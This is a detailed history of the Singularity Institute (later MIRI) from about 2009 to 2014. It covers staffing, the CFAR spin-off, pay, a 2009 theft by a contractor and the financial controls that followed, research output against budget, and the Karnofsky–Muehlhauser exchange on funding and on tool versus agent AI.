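In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* (2012), Muehlhauser reported that by July 2012 the Institute had taken on nearly a dozen remote researchers, a few of them full-time, and half a dozen research associates. He estimated that volunteers were doing two to five times as much work per month as in the previous few years. Staff kept logs of their work, and the Institute had begun to advertise its vacancies. It had no written job descriptions, because Muehlhauser thought roles in such a small organisation changed too quickly.

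Contractors supplied much more labour than volunteers. MIRI bought more than 2,500 hours of contract work in 2013, equal to about one and a quarter people working full-time for a year. More than 450 volunteers had signed up on a website built for them, but together they gave only about 25 hours a month, or about 300 hours a year. Some volunteer projects made no progress at all. Muehlhauser doubted whether the site had been worth the time it took to set up and run.

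Full-time workers were not always on the American payroll either. Malo Bourgon worked nearly full-time as a contractor before joining the team full-time in late 2012. Alex Vermeer became full-time during 2013, replacing hours lost when a colleague left in March. Both needed visas to work in Berkeley. MIRI obtained an exemption from the national cap on skilled-worker visas, which allowed Vermeer to move there in 2013 and Bourgon to plan a move for 2014.

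With so few people, senior staff did a lot of routine work. Muehlhauser handled the logistics at some of the 2013 research workshops, and later thought he should have delegated that work. He also regretted not giving Bourgon more responsibility sooner.

### How CFAR separated

The largest change in staffing came from moving rationality teaching out of the Institute. The strategic plan of August 2011 called for a new organisation to do this work, following that summer's camps. By February 2012 Salamon and Yudkowsky were leading a team temporarily named "Rationality Group", which tested lessons on small groups every week and was hiring people to write a curriculum.

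The team had become the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) by July 2012, with its own website and tax-exempt status, but the two charities' money remained entangled for the rest of the year. The Singularity Institute called CFAR "now-separate" in December. Salamon went on to run CFAR, and MIRI's returns from 2015 list her only as an unpaid director.

Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute was somewhat behind where he had hoped it would be, largely because it had "poured so much into launching CFAR". He thought the launch was perhaps the most impressive thing the Institute had done that year. He also saw it as a way to narrow the Institute's work to research on Friendly AI, which its supporters had been anxious to see.

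### How many people worked there

This table shows core staff separately from everyone else. Where a source's list of names may be incomplete, the figure is a minimum.

| Date | Core staff | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 1, on a research grant | volunteers, number unknown | Reinhart |
| May 2004 | 2 full-time, and an advocacy director on unknown terms | volunteers, number unknown | Emerson |
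| Summer 2009 | at least 2 on salaries | 15 visiting fellows | Reinhart; *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* |
| February 2011 | 4 on salaries | an estimated 6–10 in the fellows program | Karnofsky |
| February 2012 | 7 named as working that month | 11 volunteers thanked by name | MIRI |
| July 2012 | | nearly 12 remote researchers, at least 6 research associates | *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan* |
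| End of 2013 | at least 5 | more than 2,500 contractor hours in the year; more than 450 registered volunteers | MIRI |

The core staff in 2013 were Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Helm, Bourgon and Vermeer. Of the four salaried employees of early 2011, only Yudkowsky remained, as Vassar, Willey and Salamon had left.

### Officers' pay and other wages

The returns divide pay between officers and everyone else on the payroll. The shares in this table are calculated from ProPublica's figures.

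| Year | Officers' pay | Other wages | Total | Share of all spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $201,200 | $0 | $201,200 | 31% |
| 2011 | $293,547 | $27,083 | $320,630 | 34% |
| 2012 | $239,592 | $188,729 | $428,321 | 33% |
| 2013 | $221,132 | $80,257 | $301,389 | 43% |
| 2014 | $184,805 | $253,532 | $438,337 | 46% |

The 2010 figure roughly fits the salaries the staff described. Eleven months of Yudkowsky's pay, $60,000 for Vassar and $50,000 for Willey add up to $190,850. The remaining $10,350 could be benefits, because in 2014 the officers' line included both salaries and benefits. The remainder is too small to include Salamon's $36,000, and the line for other wages is empty. She may have joined the payroll only in 2011, or the Institute may have recorded her pay as a contract or a program cost.

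Officers' pay rose by $92,347 in 2011. If the Institute began counting Salamon as an officer that year, her salary and a full twelve months' pay for Yudkowsky would account for $43,350 of the rise. Pay for Muehlhauser and Helm, who both joined the staff in September, may account for some of the rest. In 2012, when Vassar left, officers' pay fell by close to a year of his salary.

Wages for staff other than officers changed far more. They rose to seven times their 2011 level in 2012, while the Institute was hiring for CFAR, and fell by more than half in 2013, after CFAR and Willey had left. The 2013 total was only $80,257, although the Institute had just promised to concentrate on research. That figure leaves out contractors, and perhaps Bourgon for as long as he worked from abroad, so it understates how much work people other than the officers were doing.

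### The first full-time Friendly AI researchers

In March 2014, nearly fourteen years after its founding, the Institute (by then renamed MIRI) announced that it had hired Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. They were its first full-time Friendly AI researchers besides Yudkowsky.

Others had worked on Friendly AI earlier, under less formal arrangements. A commenter on Reinhart's examination described AI work by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff as separate from the Institute's other activities. The visiting fellows of early 2011 were trying to model friendliness mathematically. Sotala and other remote researchers wrote papers full-time, but the Institute did not count them as part of a Friendly AI team.

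The new hires help explain why other wages more than tripled in 2014 and overtook officers' pay for the first time in these figures. Bourgon's move to Berkeley may have added to the increase. Soares became executive director in 2015, and ProPublica lists his pay for that year as $66,250 and Yudkowsky's as $112,040.

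## The money taken by a contractor in 2009, and financial controls

A contractor took $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, according to that year's tax return. This was nearly a fifth of the year's receipts. The Institute then limited access to its bank accounts and had board members monitor them. Outside accountants later examined its annual financial statements, conducting a review for 2012 and a full audit for 2016.

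### When the Institute, its donors and the public found out

The return describes a misappropriation of assets by a contractor and gives few details beyond the fact that the Institute had gone to court to recover the money. Public discussion began about sixteen months after the Institute told its donors.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The contractor took the money | 2009, possibly starting earlier |
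| The Institute found out | by December 2009 |
| Vassar told donors by email | December 2009 |
| The Institute filed its 2009 return | 2010 or early 2011 |
| Reinhart posted his reading of the return | 25 April 2011 |

The evidence for the email is a comment under *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), the first draft of Reinhart's examination. In the email, Michael Vassar, then president, wrote that the contractor had taken advantage of the Institute's trust. He said he had to limit what he disclosed while legal action was pending, but invited questions. The commenter did not know whether newsletter subscribers had received the email too.

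The Institute may not have known the full amount at first. Another reader cited an early report of an arrest that gave a figure well below $120,000, and inferred that more money was later found to be missing.

The 2009 return was due in May 2010, or in November with extensions. It was probably finished by February 2011, when Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, quoted the year's gross receipts to the dollar. Anyone who registered with the charity database GuideStar could read the return, but apparently nobody had discussed it in public. Karnofsky's notes on his conversation with the staff that month cover income, costs and salaries but do not mention the loss. Reinhart's first draft listed the loss as "Theft?", and his final version dropped the question mark.

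### How large the loss was

In his 2012 critique of the Institute, Karnofsky compared the loss with a budget of $541,080. A LessWrong user reposted part of the critique as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. The loss looks larger or smaller when compared with other figures.

| Compared with | Amount | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gross receipts in 2009 | $631,794 | 19% |
| Karnofsky's budget figure for 2009 | $541,080 | 22% |
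| Reserves at the end of 2009 if the money had not gone | $288,405 | 41% |
| Vassar's pay on the 2009 return | $52,083 | 2.3 years' pay |

The money taken would have covered the president's pay for just under two years, at the $60,000 a year that staff reported for Vassar in early 2011. It was also close to the $125,000 that ordinary donors gave in the Tallinn-Evans drive a year later.

Karnofsky's figure helps to explain why the Institute ended 2009 with so little in reserve. If it spent $541,080 that year, not counting the loss, it had a surplus of about $87,000. After the $118,803 loss, its reserves would instead have fallen by about $32,000, from roughly $201,000 to the $169,602 implied by the next return. Reinhart's draft supports this reading, as he wrote that the Institute's assets would have grown again in 2009 without the theft.

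The Institute could absorb the loss, but was left less able to handle another setback. Its reserves covered 3.2 months of spending at the 2010 rate, and would have covered 5.4 months with the missing money.

### The rule on diverted assets

Since 2008, charities filing the full Form 990 have had to report whether, during the year, they became aware of a large diversion of their assets. A diversion is any unauthorised use of a charity's money or property, including theft, whether by an officer, employee, contractor or stranger.

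Under the current instructions, a diversion is "significant" if it exceeds the smallest of three amounts:

- 5 per cent of the charity's gross receipts for the year
- 5 per cent of its total assets at the end of the year
- $250,000

Five per cent of the Institute's gross receipts was $31,590. If it owed about as much at the end of 2009 as it did a year later, 5 per cent of its total assets was about $9,600. That was the smallest of the three amounts, and the loss was about twelve times as large.

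The test uses the gross loss, so a charity cannot avoid reporting a theft by recovering the money or claiming on insurance. It also counts a diversion in the year the charity discovers it. The 2009 return is therefore evidence that the Institute discovered the loss that year, but the contractor could have taken some of the money before January 2009.

A charity that answers yes must describe what happened, the amount involved and its response. Under the current instructions, it should not name the person responsible. One LessWrong reader wanted the Institute to publish the contractor's name and contract along with the police report, but the tax rules gave it no reason to do so.

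For 2008, the Institute had used the shorter Form 990-EZ, which had no such question. For 2009, the IRS required the full form from charities with gross receipts of $500,000 or more, and the Institute was over that limit. If it had discovered the loss a year earlier, Reinhart might have found much less about it.

### Who could reach the money

According to a comment under *SIAI Fundraising*, only the contractor had the relevant access to the accounts. The job required that access, but the commenter accepted that the controls on it had been inadequate.

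Charities usually guard against this kind of theft by having one person pay the bills and another compare the bank statements with the books and invoices. Someone who does both can pay themselves and record the payment as rent. If a second person checks, the thief would need an accomplice or a convincing false invoice. Many charities also require two people to approve large payments and have a board member look over the bank statements. These checks suit small charities because they take very little extra staff time.

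A monthly check would probably have caught this loss if the contractor took the money gradually. Spread evenly over 2009, $118,803 comes to about $9,900 a month, on top of ordinary monthly spending of about $45,000. Anyone comparing the bank statements with the budget should have noticed that withdrawals were more than a fifth too high. If the contractor took the money in a few large payments shortly before December, a monthly check would have come too late to prevent some of the loss, and requiring a second person to approve payments would have been more useful.

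By spring 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer had that level of access. Others, including board members, could monitor the accounts but not move money. According to a comment under *SIAI*, board members could view transactions online at any time, and the board reviewed them at its monthly meetings.

The board had also changed, and recent major donors now held a majority. The commenter mentioned this when readers asked about preventing another theft, but did not say that the theft had caused the change. A donor majority was an advantage because most of the people reviewing the payments had given some of the money and did not work for the Institute, though none of them necessarily knew how to read accounts.

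Willey joined in December 2009, the month of Vassar's email. In a May 2012 comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser gave her most of the credit for consolidating the Institute's bank accounts, which three or four people now checked regularly. Consolidation helps because payments are easy to hide in a forgotten account. A reader suggested also requiring two people to approve any transfer above $5,000 or $10,000. It is unclear whether the Institute did this.

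### Criminal charges and repayment

According to a comment under *SIAI*, the Institute pressed criminal charges instead of suing because it wanted to deter anyone else from trying the same thing. The drawback was that the victim of a crime does not control the prosecution, and prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof than a civil claimant. But a criminal court can order repayment, so the choice is consistent with Reinhart's statement that the Institute was seeking restitution.

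In spring 2011 the case was still in court and the Institute had not recovered most of the money. A commenter later recalled Muehlhauser saying, around the time he became executive director, that a trial was scheduled. In May 2012, another reader inferred from one of Muehlhauser's updates that the criminal case had not worked out, but this does not establish how the case ended.

The tax returns suggest that the Institute got little of the money back over the next few years. If the settlement on the 2014 return and the small unexplained additions to net assets in 2012 and 2013 were all repayments, the Institute recovered $21,925, or 18 per cent of what the contractor took.

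Larger repayments before then would probably have left some trace. ProPublica's figures show no miscellaneous revenue from 2010 to 2012 and only $3,079 in 2013. In 2011 the change in net assets matched the deficit exactly, so no repayment was added directly to the balance that year. Such a repayment in 2010 would not show in the figures, but the comment from spring 2011 makes a large one unlikely. After 2014, changes in the value of investments could hide any further payments.

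### What the loss said about the Institute

Some readers thought the theft especially embarrassing because of the Institute's mission. One wrote in 2011 that an organisation trying to protect humanity from extinction had failed to protect itself from an everyday organisational risk. Another asked why a group that worked on one kind of risk should be embarrassed by failing at a different kind. The first reader answered that the Institute needed money to do its work, and that it also promoted a way of thinking that was supposed to help with practical goals.

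The second part of that answer is more persuasive. People can know how to analyse the dangers of AI without knowing how to reconcile a bank account. But the Institute was running rationality camps, and teaching good judgment to others invited questions about its own. The theft is still weak evidence about its research, because the failure was in a routine task that it had left to one person.

Another reader argued that stealing code was not much harder than stealing money, so anyone funding AI research to reduce its dangers should demand security comparable to that of a laboratory handling the deadliest germs. Others replied that the Institute was not close to building an AI, and that its rules for handling such code would be much stricter than its rules for money. One of them, who had no connection with the Institute, was at least 95 per cent confident of this. A more moderate commenter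 said that one failure of internal controls makes future ones more likely.

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky gave the theft as one of several reasons to doubt the Institute's competence. He argued that a loss so large relative to the budget should not happen in such a small organisation, and that it represented "a major failure of hiring and/or internal controls". He also objected that the Institute had never published a satisfactory account of what had happened and where the case stood, though he accepted that it might have to leave out some details.

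After reading a draft, Muehlhauser told Karnofsky (2012) that the complaints about "past organizational competence" were generally correct. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, published in July 2012, he wrote that Karnofsky was right to be concerned about the theft and the lack of public statements.

In the comments, Muehlhauser argued in partial defence that thefts of this size were more common than they looked, because many charities kept quiet about them. He knew of one that had lost more and told nobody. He expected donors to punish the Institute for its honesty, though he agreed that they should hold it responsible for the loss.

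A participant in the board's discussion wrote that the board had expected this reaction but reported the theft anyway, because it did not want secrets that others could expose and felt that it owed donors the truth. The commenter had also read that people who embezzle from charities often move from one to the next until one is willing to accept the embarrassment of prosecuting.

The board deserves credit for going to the police and emailing donors within weeks of a very awkward discovery. It deserves less credit for reporting the loss on the tax return, because the form required an answer. Telling donors privately did not answer Karnofsky's objection, since a prospective donor in 2011 had to learn of the loss from a tax return or from Reinhart's summary of it.

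The loss does not seem to have reduced donations much. Gifts rose sharply in 2010, the year after Vassar's email. They fell in 2011, when the loss became widely known, but that fall could have had many other causes.

### From the 2011 promises to an audit

In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute promised to improve its finances and governance by following the guidelines of Charity Navigator, a website that rates charities. It carried out some of these promises sooner than others.

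| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Publish the Forms 990 | A page with returns going back to 2000 |
| Publish audited accounts | Accountant's reviews for 2012 to 2015, audits from 2016 |
| Grow to five independent board members | Four unpaid directors in 2014 |
| Publish policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers and keeping records | A policies section on the current website, of unknown date |

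The promised policies offer some protection against theft. A conflict-of-interest policy requires directors to declare when they stand to gain from a payment, and a whistleblower policy protects staff who report a colleague. A records policy requires the charity to keep invoices so that they can be checked later. Charities that file the full Form 990 must state whether they have all three policies, although federal tax law does not require charities to adopt them.

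Of the four unpaid directors in 2014, only Vassar had been part of the institute's management. Kevin Fischer, one of the other three, was treasurer, so someone outside the paid staff was formally responsible for the money. By 2016 the treasurer was Malo Bourgon, the chief operating officer, which made independent checks by the rest of the board and the auditor more important.

The Institute was still not ready for the promised audit in July 2012. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, a reader reported that a friend studying accounting would never give to a charity without audited accounts. The Institute replied that an outside accountant already prepared its tax returns and that it was now hiring a bookkeeper. It said its books needed to be in better order before an accountant would sign off on them, which would require donations, and that anyone concerned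 could earmark a gift for the audit. It was also looking for an accounting firm that would work for free, which was about number 27 on its "urgent to-do list".

This was a reasonable explanation for not having an audit, which can be expensive for a small charity. It is a weaker excuse for the state of the books, which were still not ready for an audit two and a half years after the theft. Good bookkeeping is one of the cheaper protections against another theft.

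A commenter added that the Institute had recently passed an IRS audit. An IRS audit checks whether a charity has followed the tax rules, and does not replace an independent audit of its accounts. The commenter also said that the IRS expected charities to have their accounts audited once donations reached $2 million a year. The commenter probably confused this with California law, which requires an audit for charities with yearly revenue of $2 million or more, not counting government grants.

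That law probably explains the timing of the first audit. In ProPublica's figures, which begin with 2010, the charity's revenue first passed $2 million in 2016, when it reached $2,358,852. MIRI's published list of reports changes from reviews to audits in the same year. The charity may have wanted an audit anyway, but it kept its 2011 promise only when the law required one.

The reviews from 2012 were still an improvement. A loss equal to a fifth of the budget might well stand out in a review, but a smaller theft recorded as an ordinary expense could easily be missed. An auditor has a better chance of finding it by confirming balances with the bank and tracing a sample of payments to their invoices.

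## What the budget could and could not pay for

In early 2011 the Institute could afford four employees and a house of visiting fellows, with almost nothing left to hire another researcher. But lack of money was probably not the main reason it had published so little technical research, because in 2013 it published far more on a similar budget.

### The budget of early 2011

The staff put expenses at about $500,000 a year when they spoke to Karnofsky in February 2011, probably leaving out the Summit.

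| Item | Cost a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four salaries | $226,000 | 45% |
| Visiting Fellows Program, at $15,000 a month | $180,000 | 36% |
| Everything else | $94,000 | 19% |
| Total | about $500,000 | 100% |

"Everything else" had to cover payroll taxes, insurance, accountants, travel and websites. The employer's share of payroll tax on the four salaries would have been about $17,000, which leaves $77,000, or about $6,400 a month. Carl Shulman was helping Anna Salamon get the Institute's ideas into academic journals, but the staff did not list him among the employees, so any pay he received may have come out of this money too. Hiring a second researcher at Yudkowsky's salary would have used up the entire $77,000.

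Most of the work on Friendly AI theory at the time came under the fellows program. According to Jasen Murray, who ran it, the fellows were modelling friendliness and revising updateless decision theory, which concerns how an agent should choose when others can predict its choices. They also worked on increasing human intelligence and on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why there is no sign of alien life. The 36 per cent that went to the program is therefore a generous estimate of the Institute's spending on technical research.

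The tax returns give higher totals, mainly because they include the Summit. If the Summit broke even, spending on everything else rose from about $486,000 in 2010 to $673,610 in 2011.

Higher pay for officers and other employees accounts for $119,430 of that increase. The fellows program also ended in March, which should have saved up to $135,000 over the rest of the year, so the Institute must have spent roughly $200,000 more on other things. Much of the growth in 2011 seems to have paid for teaching and events, judging by the year's activities listed in *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far* (Louie, 2011), by Louie Helm, the director of development. The Institute had run a one-week rationality camp, a ten-week one and a second, smaller Summit in Salt Lake City, and had set up a group of seven research associates.

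### What the money produced

The table combines the milestones in *SIAI*, the achievements the Singularity Institute listed in its 2011 plan, and Helm's list for that year. It is not a complete bibliography.

| Year | Papers and other writing | Events and programs |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | *Creating Friendly AI*; *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* | |
| 2005 | Two chapters for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*; a long essay on explanation | Talks at Stanford and two other venues |
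| 2006 | | First Summit |
| 2007 | A blog, interviews and an introductory video | Summit |
| 2008 | Publication of the book chapters | Summit; summer interns |
| 2009 | Five papers; the last of Yudkowsky's main essays on rationality | Summit; five talks; LessWrong; visiting fellows |
| 2010 | *Timeless Decision Theory*; at least three other papers | Summit; a decision theory workshop |
| 2011 | Three book chapters and four other papers; introductory websites | Two Summits; two rationality camps |

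Dividing spending by the number of papers gives a very rough cost per paper. In 2009 the Institute spent about $346,000 outside the Summit, or $69,000 for each of that year's five papers. In 2011 the figure was $96,000 for each of seven papers. Both figures are far above the true cost of a paper, since most of the money went to other work. Rachael Briggs's grant to write a paper was $20,000.

The comparison also leaves out the Institute's work other than papers. By August 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over twenty places. The budget has no separate line for the site, and most of its value came from Yudkowsky's time and from people who wrote there without pay. It brought in many of the larger donors, so it was probably one of the best uses of the Institute's money.

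Very little of the writing was technical. MIRI later reviewed its public Friendly AI research from 2000 to 2012 and found a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers, two by Peter de Blanc and one by Daniel Dewey. Of the five papers from 2009, only de Blanc's made the list. The other four dealt with forecasting, arms control and machine ethics, which may have been useful but did not cover methods for building AI.

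As the Institute grew, it moved away from research. From 2000 to 2004 it was essentially Yudkowsky working on Friendly AI. By 2006, when large donors were giving more, most of its effort went into outreach, and that did not change until early 2013.

### The same budget in 2013

Muehlhauser judged that MIRI produced about as much public Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all earlier years combined, and possibly more. The year's output included five papers and seven technical reports. One paper showed how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without paradox. Another described programs that cooperate after proving facts about each other's code. A third examined the "Löbian obstacle", which arises when a machine that acts only on what it can prove has to decide whether to approve a successor that uses the same rules of proof. By Löb's theorem, the machine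 generally cannot prove that those rules are reliable.

MIRI spent $702,093 that year, only 4 per cent more than the Institute had spent in 2011, excluding the Summit. From 2009 to 2012 the Institute had spent about $3.5 million, including conferences. The money available for research had hardly changed, but staff no longer had to divide their time between research, the Summit and rationality training.

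Muehlhauser called his judgment subjective, and he was reviewing a year in which he had been in charge. He also limited it to "public-facing" work. Counting unpublished research, he thought that Yudkowsky alone had made far more progress from 2000 to 2012 than MIRI and its workshops made in 2013. Outsiders cannot check this, though some of the 2013 papers grew out of Yudkowsky's earlier work with Marcello Herreshoff and others. Donors had therefore paid years earlier for some of the research that appeared in 2013.

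In November 2012, four researchers met for a week in an experimental workshop and produced the main result of the paper on probabilities. MIRI held five workshops in 2013, attended by 35 researchers, only three of whom held a university post of assistant professor or above. The Institute could have afforded meetings this small in 2011, but it did not know whom to invite and had not written down the problems for them to work on.

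### What the Institute said more money would buy

In its August 2011 plan, the Singularity Institute described two levels of activity. If donations stayed the same, it would keep running the Summit, redesign its website, expand its volunteer program and add four to eight research associates. Yudkowsky would finish his books on rationality and go back to working on Friendly AI.

The second level required another $500,000 a year, which would pay for:

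- two more full-time researchers
- a two-week summer program for young people who had done very well in mathematics or computing contests
- large prizes for solving important problems
- visits by tenured professors during their sabbaticals
- workshops or seminars, perhaps with other organisations

The plan gave no separate prices for its items. Hiring the two researchers at salaries between Salamon's $36,000 and Yudkowsky's $88,200 would have cost $72,000 to $176,400 before taxes and benefits. That would have left at least $300,000 for the other four items, so hiring was probably the smaller part of the request.

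Annual donations did grow by more than $500,000. They were $665,208 higher in 2013 than in 2011, although the XRP gift inflated that figure, and in 2014 they were still $573,345 higher than in 2011. The workshops began in 2013, one of them at Oxford, and in March 2014 MIRI hired two researchers who had taken part in them. The workshops did not need an extra $500,000 a year, since MIRI spent less in total in 2013 than in 2011. A steadier income would have mattered more for the two hires, whose salaries MIRI had to keep paying.

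The staff told Karnofsky that building a Friendly AI might cost several million dollars a year once the groundwork and the team were ready. That was several times the Institute's total spending in 2010.

### Whether money was the constraint

There is some direct evidence that the Institute was short of cash. In the 2011 plan, it wanted lines of credit to smooth out "recurring cash-flow pinches" when it had to make payroll or rent event spaces. It paid its researchers little, and its savings at the end of 2010 would have covered less than six months of its 2011 spending. Muehlhauser wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that four people had outlined a paper making the broad case for working on AI risk but lacked the resources to write it.

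Some supporters thought the whole field was short of money. The LessWrong post *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* argued that neither the Institute nor anyone else had the staff, expertise and money to produce much research. Its model included the fraction of AI researchers who would take safety seriously if a hundred good papers appeared in the right journals, and the cost of one such paper. At the $20,000 that Briggs received, a hundred papers would cost $2 million, about three times what the Institute spent in 2011 on everything except the Summit. The Institute could not have paid for them even if it had found enough people to write them.

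In February 2011, the staff told Karnofsky, "we don't have immediate plans for more funding". They said they were considering better living and working space, and that Vassar's proposed panel of experts needed money but might not be part of the Institute. They also wanted a small surplus in case they met someone worth hiring.

Helm later disputed that this was the Institute's position. In the comments under the winter 2011 appeal, he said it was a lie to call the conversation an interview with the Institute, because Murray had run a student program and knew nothing about the Institute's funding needs. Karnofsky replied that he had asked Vassar, the president, whom to meet, and Vassar had sent him to Murray. Vassar and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had also sent corrections to the notes before publication. Helm thanked Karnofsky and said he had not known these details. Since Vassar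 and Willey had seen the statement and let it stand, it is fair to treat it as the Institute's view at the time.

By the end of 2011 the Institute had a list of plans, but it was still unclear what difference an extra dollar would make. The winter appeal listed the next Summit first, but one supporter pointed out that the conference at least broke even, so their donation would make no difference to it. The supporter added that the second item, a new website, was not exciting. In a January 2012 comment on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the Institute's representatives now implied they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

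The Institute had also wasted effort by changing direction. The staff cited Flare, a programming language that Yudkowsky started and then dropped after deciding it was the wrong problem to solve, as one reason they had few impressive achievements. Abandoning a bad idea is sensible, and a larger budget might just have paid for more work on Flare before anyone stopped.

Weak management explains the slow progress better than a lack of money does. Muehlhauser said in May 2012 that money was not what had kept the Institute from having many of the basics, such as a donor database, a strategic plan and proper tracking of expenses. These were all in a beginner's guide to running a charity. He did think the Institute now needed more money, because it could finally use it well. Yudkowsky said he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the available funding had kept it going until someone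 came along who could.

According to MIRI, a simple task in mid-2012 could require several documents that nobody had written and a report that would not load in the payroll system. The charity fixed many of these problems during 2013 with roughly the same number of staff, but the work took up much of the executives' time. Even at the end of that year, only one of its five full-time employees was a researcher.

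By spring 2014 MIRI said its ability to spend money on its most valuable work was "much greater than it was one year ago". It had three full-time researchers, about 25 past workshop participants who had done well and wanted to return, and about 40 promising applicants, and it had published descriptions of several open problems. Its goal for the year was $1.7 million, well above any previous budget. This suggests that in 2011 the Institute was short of suitable researchers and well-defined problems for them, and that money became the tighter limit only after it had found some of both.

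### Karnofsky's case against funding the Institute

GiveWell already had doubts about the Institute in June 2010, when Karnofsky wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments, Nick Beckstead compared giving to voting, which can be reasonable even though one vote in some swing states has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding a US presidential election, because so much depends on the result. Karnofsky replied that small probabilities did not bother him if he trusted the numbers, but he had no sense of the Institute's chance of success except that it seemed very low.

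Karnofsky raised the same problem with Jaan Tallinn in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn wanted more research into tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He accepted that it was hard to value such tools when nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky said that this was exactly his issue.

In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full case, with three objections to the Institute's argument. The first was that even a carefully designed Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous. Even if the Institute had a formal argument for its safety and a hundred of the world's most qualified people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. The proof might contain a mistake, or its definition of safety might be wrong. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that people discovered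 only after it had begun to change things. He argued that plans this complex usually fail without feedback, and the Institute's approach seemed to allow no experiments first.

His second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this kind of system a tool, and he called a system that carries out its chosen action an agent. He thought almost all software could run as a tool. A very capable tool could also help people solve the problem of Friendliness, he thought, which might make earlier work on it pointless. He argued that the Institute could be increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

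The third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to general AI. If specialised systems improved gradually, they might change the world so much that theories from 2012 no longer applied. He compared some of the work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would prove irrelevant or unimportant. He therefore concluded that the research would most likely have no effect, and that any effect would probably be harmful.

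Karnofsky also doubted the organisation itself, which he thought had not argued its case clearly or won impressive endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil supported it, but their talks at the Summit suggested they disagreed with its central views. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, yet they had few of the achievements he would expect from such people. The Institute had also avoided tests such as developing a commercial product. It published little for the size of its staff, and its core staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong and rationality training than on AI. The 2009 theft added to his concerns.

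Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. Karnofsky regarded this as "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone demands money by promising an enormous reward that is almost certainly imaginary. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later. He argued that withholding money would give the Institute a reason to improve. He did not want to cut off all its funding, but he thought the case for giving it some was stronger than the case for giving it as much as it had.

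### Muehlhauser's reply

Muehlhauser answered two months later in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*. He argued that AI was the most important threat to humanity's survival because it would probably arrive before the other threats, and because a Friendly AI could protect people from them. He also argued that the Institute could do things universities could not, such as hiring people with unusual backgrounds and reaching young mathematicians through fiction.

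He agreed that building a Friendly AI would be very hard, but thought that not trying would be worse because someone would then almost certainly build an unfriendly one. The first objection therefore mattered only if the second was right and there was a safer alternative.

On tools, he relied on a separate reply, in which Yudkowsky argued that designing a tool would take much the same expertise as designing an agent, because a tool would need a model of the world and a way of identifying what its user wanted. A tool could also go wrong in ways that were hard to foresee. Agents would be more powerful, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. A Friendly AI team could use tools in its research if it found a safe way to do so.

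He answered the third objection by describing the team's purpose differently. The team would develop experts who understood how the mathematics of an AI affected the things people value, and who could tell which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than commit to one design decades in advance. He also argued that the case did not depend on a sudden jump, because machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do what people wanted, and working out how to make them safer could take a long time.

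This was a reasonable answer, but it made the Institute harder to assess. A donor can much more easily check whether a team has solved a stated problem than whether it has become expert in a broad subject. Karnofsky replied that a broader mission required a more impressive organisation.

Muehlhauser conceded much of the criticism of the organisation, including that its arguments were often vague, that it had not tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He rejected commercial products as a distraction from its main work. He blamed the theft on two former employees, although the tax return mentions a contractor. He reported that the Institute had won judgments against both for the full amount earlier in 2012 and had so far recovered several thousand dollars.

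He defended the time spent on outreach by saying that a Friendly AI team needed "at least a few million dollars a year" and enough talented people who cared about the problem, and that the Institute had to build a movement before it could get either. The events of 2013 support his point about people better than his point about money. MIRI started serious research on about $700,000 a year, and its workshops drew on mathematicians who already knew its work. But about half of the 23 applicants who attended that year had little or no previous contact with MIRI, so it might have found some of them earlier by advertising a workshop.

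Muehlhauser also objected to the donor-advised fund because the charity that runs such a fund is not legally bound to follow the donor's wishes. He thought reforming the Institute would be easier than replacing it, since it already had supporters, staff and experience. Karnofsky had acknowledged that the new leadership looked better. The improvements of the next two years suggest that Muehlhauser was right about reform, but they do not settle whether the research was worth funding.

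### Costs at Oxford and at the later MIRI

The closest academic comparison was the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to a figure that circulated on LessWrong, employing a postdoctoral researcher there cost about $200,000 for two years, including travel. At that price, $500,000 a year would have paid for five researchers.

The Institute paid its own researchers less than $100,000 a year, but FHI published more. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the Institute lacked FHI's "publishing productivity and its university credibility". However, donors could not assume that every post at Oxford would produce work on AI. The person who quoted the cost of a post there guessed that FHI had to hire two or three people to find one as productive as its best researchers, which would put the real cost of a good researcher at $200,000 to $300,000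 a year. FHI had also recently hired Dewey, who wrote one of the Institute's three technical papers before 2013, so the two groups recruited from the same small pool of people.

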